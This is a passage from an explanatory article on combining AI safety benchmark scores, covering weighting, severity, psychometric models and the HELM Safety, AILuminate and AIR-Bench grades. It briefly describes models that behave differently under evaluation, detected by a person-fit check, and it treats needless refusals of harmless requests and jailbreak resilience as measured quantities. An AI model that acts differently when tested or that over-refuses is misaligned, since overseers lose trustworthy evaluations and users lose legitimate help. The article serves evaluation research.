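Real suites are just as lopsided. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list five of their eight benchmarks as tests of harm refusal and only one as a test of over-refusal. If A and B had the same results as above on all six, A would lead by 10 points on the mean of the six benchmarks. Pooling the items would give 2,732 harm items and 1,318 over-refusal items, and cut A's lead to about 5 points. The two methods give different leads because they weight the two kinds of test differently, even though both methods look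 neutral.

The simplest remedy is to average overlapping tests first, then combine the groups with chosen weights. Correlations help to find the overlaps, but tests are redundant when they cover the same harms, so a high correlation alone is a poor reason to merge them. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models almost identically, so dropping one would barely change a ranking of current models. But if one covered fraud and the other covered weapons, a safety score might still need both, just as a price index includes two goods whose prices rise together.

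### Weights based on exposure and severity

Yu and colleagues propose borrowing weights from safety engineering, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. A benchmark's failure rate would count in proportion to how often people make that kind of request and how much damage a bad answer does. When they combine failure rates with real-world prevalence, they calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose after deployment.

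Suppose users send each of the two models above 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones of the borderline kind that over-refusal tests contain. Model A gives 5 harmful answers and 4,000 needless refusals, while model B gives 20 and 2,500. Choosing A avoids 15 harmful answers but adds 1,500 needless refusals, so A is better only if one harmful answer is worse than 100 needless refusals. A company could estimate the numbers of requests from its logs, but how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer is a value judgement, and the right judgement will differ between a weapons request and a request for a rude joke.

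Few benchmarks provide the severity part. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those base the levels on prior research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their developers' judgement or labels from a language model, or have no stated basis for the levels.

Even on a severity scale from 1 to 5, adding up the scores can mislead. Ten failures at level 2 and four at level 5 both add up to 20. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the four level 5 failures are together 400 times as bad as the ten level 2 failures. Yu and colleagues therefore ask benchmark developers to state whether the levels are equal steps, follow a power law or mark a catastrophic threshold.

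They also convert failure rates into money, estimating a medium-sized platform's annual liability at around $10,000 under typical severity assumptions. This is useful for budgeting but much less useful for rare disasters, because an expected loss depends heavily on how the analyst estimates the worst cases. Past frequencies also predict deliberate misuse poorly, since people who want a harmful answer will look for the areas where a model is weak.

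An index gives zero weight to whatever it leaves out. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 benchmarks test only predefined, known risks, and only two test for entirely unforeseen ones. They suggest adding a safety margin, as engineers do, when extrapolating from a benchmark to deployment, though choosing its size would again take judgement.

### How much of a total score comes from one trait

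For a reflective score, the data can show how far one trait accounts for the total. A *bifactor model* gives each item two sources of variation, a general trait that affects every item and a specific trait that affects only the items in its domain:

P(pass) = σ(a_g θ_g + a_s θ_s − d)

The subscripts stand for general and specific, and d sets the item's difficulty. The specific traits are uncorrelated with the general trait and with each other, so each captures only what its domain's items share beyond the general trait.

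*Omega hierarchical* (ω_H) is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the general trait. In the usual version for continuous items, it is

ω_H = (sum of the general loadings)² / (variance of the total score)

A hypothetical test has three domains of ten items each. Every item has a variance of 1 and the same two loadings, and any variance the two traits don't explain is noise.

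| General loading | Domain loading | Reliability of the total | ω_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The two tests are almost equally reliable, but the general trait accounts for only about half of the variance in the second. A benchmark could therefore give nearly the same score every time and still measure a mixture of traits.

Stewart and colleagues didn't fit a bifactor model to HarmBench, but the correlations between their three traits allow a rough estimate. They fit well with a general trait that is identical to the contextual trait and correlates at 0.785 with the standard trait and 0.603 with the copyright trait. If each type is weighted by its number of items and noise is ignored, this general trait explains a little over 80% of the variance in the total. Many researchers treat a total with an ω_H above 0.8 as mainly a measure of one trait.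 HarmBench's total might therefore be good enough for a rough ranking, even though three traits predict the responses better than one.

The estimate is shaky because it assumes that models vary equally on all three traits, and because solving for the general trait exactly gives it an impossible correlation of 1.02 with the contextual trait. Such results are common in small samples. Even a high ω_H wouldn't show what the general trait is. It could be a tendency to refuse, general ability or something about the judge.

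### When a domain score adds information

A benchmark can report a score for each domain instead of a total, but a domain score based on only a few items can be so noisy that the total is a better guide to that domain. In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed reporting a subscore only if it predicts the test-taker's true standing in its domain better than the total score does.

A domain's subscore predicts the domain's true score better than the total does if the subscore's reliability exceeds the squared correlation between the domain's true score and the error-free total, multiplied by the total's reliability. Suppose a benchmark has 20 cybercrime items with a reliability of 0.70, the correlation is 0.90, and the total has a reliability of 0.95. The product is 0.90² × 0.95 ≈ 0.77, which is higher than 0.70, so the total predicts a model's tendency to refuse cybercrime requests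 better than the cybercrime subscore does. With 60 similar items, the subscore's reliability would rise to about 0.88, making it the better predictor. The subscore would also be the better predictor with only 20 items if the correlation were 0.70, because the product would fall to about 0.47.

Under the same rough assumptions, HarmBench's copyright score would need a reliability of about 0.52, its contextual score 0.83 and its standard score 0.86. All three could plausibly reach these levels, since each has at least 99 items. Separate scores for harassment and general harm would be harder to justify because HarmBench has only 25 and 22 items in those domains.

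When domain subscores are noisy, analysts can use a multidimensional IRT model instead of relying on the total score. It estimates each domain's trait from the responses in that domain and also uses responses from other domains, in proportion to how strongly the domains correlate. This gives more precise estimates for most AI models, but it also pulls an unusual model's estimates towards the typical pattern. That is a drawback in safety testing, where the tester may be looking for unusual weaknesses.

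Haberman's criterion can also miss individual models that the total score describes poorly, because it concerns average accuracy across all test-takers. *Person-fit* statistics can help by measuring how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one such statistic on models instructed to be as cautious as possible, in some runs only on requests from their weakest harm category. With a cut-off that would flag 10% of ordinary models, it flagged at least 80% of the runs with selective caution. They designed the check to catch models that behave differently under evaluation, but it could also identify models whose total score is a poor summary.

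### What to do with items that show DIF

If an item works differently for two developers' models, an analyst can remove it, keep it but use different parameters for each developer, or report it separately from the main score.

Removing flagged items is simple, keeps the score easy to recompute, and usually changes the total very little. The HarmBench audit flagged 13 of 398 items under the single score. Even if one model passed all 13 and another failed them all, dropping them would change the gap between the two models by only about 3 percentage points, though that could still reverse a close ranking. If the flagged items all concern one harm, removing them also means the benchmark covers that harm less well.

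Under partial invariance, the item is kept but has separate parameters for each group. An item with a = 1 might have b = 0 for one developer's models and b = 1 for another's. At θ = 1, the first developer's models pass it 73% of the time and the second's 50%, but the scoring treats both results as evidence of the same trait level. This makes sense if a faulty judge or translation lowered the second figure. But if the second developer allows more of these requests, the adjustment keeps the additional harmful answers from lowering its models' scores.

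The right treatment therefore depends on why the item shows DIF:

| Cause | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| A translation changed the request | Correct it and test again, or use separate parameters until then |
| The judge misreads one developer's style | Regrade the saved answers |
| A developer trained on the exact prompt | Remove the item for every model |
| A developer has a more permissive policy | Keep the item and report the difference apart |

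If the analyst doesn't know the cause, publishing the score with and without the item would show whether the item affects the score. The policy difference isn't a problem in a formative index, because such an index doesn't depend on a single trait explaining every response. The item only has to be relevant, and the judge has to grade it correctly.

### HELM Safety's average

Each of HELM Safety's five benchmarks counts for a fifth of the overall score, regardless of size. Kaiyom and colleagues sampled their BBQ questions from a pool of 58,492 and used 100 prompts for SimpleSafetyTests.

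Three of the benchmarks and about half of XSTest consist of harmful requests, which make up roughly 70% of the score. Bias questions make up 20%, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones make up about 10%. If models A and B tied on the bias questions, A would lead by about 9 points.

A saturated benchmark has little influence on the ranking, whatever its nominal weight. Based on the 2025 scores of six well-known models, HarmBench could move the overall mean by almost 12 points, and each of the other four benchmarks by no more than 1.6. The ranking therefore mostly follows HarmBench, including its copyright items.

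Rescaling each benchmark's scores to have the same spread would restore equal influence, but it would magnify small differences on the saturated ones. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 20 on HarmBench, failing one SimpleSafetyTests prompt would lower the combined score as much as failing 40 HarmBench requests. Replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones would be better for ranking models. For a release decision, a high score on a saturated test is still useful, since it shows that the model meets a minimum standard.

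Kaiyom and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo refused every SimpleSafetyTests prompt except one, which asked for an email persuading strangers to send the user money. Such a failure lowers the mean HELM Safety score by at most 0.2 percentage points. The researchers warn that HELM Safety can't show that a model is safe, though it can help people find ways in which a model is unsafe.

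### The case for simple averages

For many purposes, few alternatives are better than a simple average. Anyone with the responses can recompute it, and a developer that disagrees with the weights can see what they are. An item response theory (IRT) score depends on the software, the priors and the other models in the pool, so a model's score can change when someone adds unrelated models.

Estimated weights also add error. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that equal weights often predict about as well as weights estimated from data, particularly in small samples. Safety benchmarks have the same problem, because an item's discrimination (how well it separates models), when estimated from a small pool of models, can shrink sharply in a new pool. A more basic problem is that discrimination doesn't measure importance. If every current model refuses a request about a biological weapon,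 that item doesn't separate them, and a statistical analysis may drop it. A safety index should probably keep it, because a future model that fails it would be dangerous.

Being able to choose questions also makes tampering possible. Ai2 found that a tenth of the questions generally gave nearly the same ranking of models, but warns that someone could use the estimates used to choose those questions to remove the most informative safety questions instead, which might let an unsafe model pass. Fixing the questions and their weights makes such tampering easier to spot.

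The plain average ranked models on hidden questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did, which supports using averages to predict results on more questions of the same kind. But the comparison favoured the average, because the hidden questions had the same mixture of content as the questions being averaged. A customer who cares mostly about one kind of harm needs a prediction for a different mixture.

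The strongest objection is that people can mistake a simple average for a neutral one. Weighting five benchmarks equally, weighting 12 hazards equally and weighting all items equally are three different value judgements. Publishing the domain scores alongside the average lets readers apply other weights and takes almost no extra work once the test is complete.

### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons does something like this with AILuminate, which gives a chatbot an overall grade and one for each type of hazard. As MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains, version 1.1 covers 12 hazards with 1,000 official prompts each. The overall grade uses the share of all responses that violate the standard, so defamation and weapons of mass destruction count equally. The current version is 1.4, which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used as the baseline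 for a test of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It has the same grade bands:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

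The reference combines the two small open-weight models that do best on the benchmark. Comparing a system with the reference on each hazard partly corrects for some hazards having harder prompts. A "Poor" on privacy and a "Good" on hate mean the system is weaker on privacy *relative to the reference*, which is the kind of claim the responses can support. If the reference models share a weakness with the rest of the industry, though, every system may get a "Good" for a hazard that none of them handles well. A system's grade can also fall when the reference improves, even if the system hasn't changed.

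The hazard grades are essential because the overall grade can hide a serious failure. Suppose the reference violates the standard in 2% of all responses and 1% of those about weapons. A system that violates it in 12% of responses about weapons and 0.5% of those about each of the other 11 hazards would have an overall rate of 1.46%. The system would get a "Good" overall because that is 0.73 times the reference rate, but a "Poor" on weapons, where its rate is 12 times the reference rate.

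Hazard grades can also depend on very few responses. If the reference has five violations in 1,000 responses, a system with seven gets a "Good" and one with eight gets a "Fair". False alarms by the judge can change a grade too. If a system violates the standard in 0.2% of its responses and the reference does so in 1%, the system should get a "Very Good". But if the judge also flags 2% of safe responses, the measured rates rise to about 2.2% and 3.0%, and the grade drops to "Good". Maple and colleagues found that their language-model judges did tend to label safe responses as unsafe.

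AILuminate does not count over-refusal. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could produce nothing hazardous and nothing useful, but considers such a system an outlier. Model A is less extreme, but its caution would still improve its AILuminate score, which would not reflect the 40% of harmless requests it refuses. Someone choosing a chatbot would need a separate test of usefulness.

Resistance to jailbreaks is also measured separately from the safety grade. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on the same prompts before and after applying 11 kinds of attack. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. This difference of 7.6 percentage points is the *resilience gap*. Three of the five larger systems had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognised the form of the attack and refused it regardless of the request inside.

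The gap is useful only alongside the two rates used to calculate it. A system whose rate of safe responses falls from 99% to 92% has a larger gap than one whose rate falls from 80% to 78%, but it is safer in both conditions.

### Averages and worst domains

An average lets a strong result in one domain make up for a weak one in another. Reporting the score for the worst domain instead prevents this. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published AIR-Bench scores for eight models that show how much this choice matters. The overall score is the mean of the scores in four broad categories.

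| Model | Average | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Qwen3 ranks above Gemini by average score but below it by lowest category score. Ranking by lowest category score also moves Grok-4 from last place to sixth, although the bottom three are so close that their order means little. First place depends on how the categories are weighted. GPT-5 leads Claude because of a 17-point advantage in system and operational risks. Claude would come first if that category counted for less than about 12% of the score and the other three shared the rest equally.

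Every model except GPT-5 also scores lowest on system and operational risks, so the last column is almost a ranking on that category alone. As with any gap between domains, the low scores could be due to either the models or the prompts.

Noise also lowers worst-domain scores, because at least one domain is likely to score below its true pass rate by chance. If a model's true pass rate is 90% in each of 12 domains, its lowest observed score will average about 85% with 100 prompts per domain, and between 88% and 89% with 1,000. Comparing worst-domain scores is therefore unfair when benchmarks have different numbers of domains or prompts.

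An average score suits decisions in which better results on one kind of harm can reasonably make up for worse results on another. A researcher tracking general progress, or a company choosing a chatbot for ordinary office work, could use one if its weights roughly reflect the requests and harms they expect. A hospital or a bank should give more weight to its own area, or look only at the scores for the relevant domains.

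Worst-domain reporting is better for deciding whether to release a model that could help someone cause severe harm. Attackers don't sample evenly from the 12 hazards, and an excellent record on defamation doesn't stop a model from helping someone who wants a weapon. Worst-domain reporting also highlights weaknesses, which these tests can establish. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that its results have only negative predictive power, so a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't prove that the system is safe.

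For release decisions, setting a minimum standard in each domain is usually more sensible than using the lowest score, because the standard can be stricter for weapons than for defamation. But if a model safe enough to meet all 12 standards has a 5% chance of failing each one because of noise, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Testers can reduce false failures by repeating the test with new prompts in the domains where the model failed. They should also retest domains where it narrowly passed, to avoid passing an unsafe model by luck.
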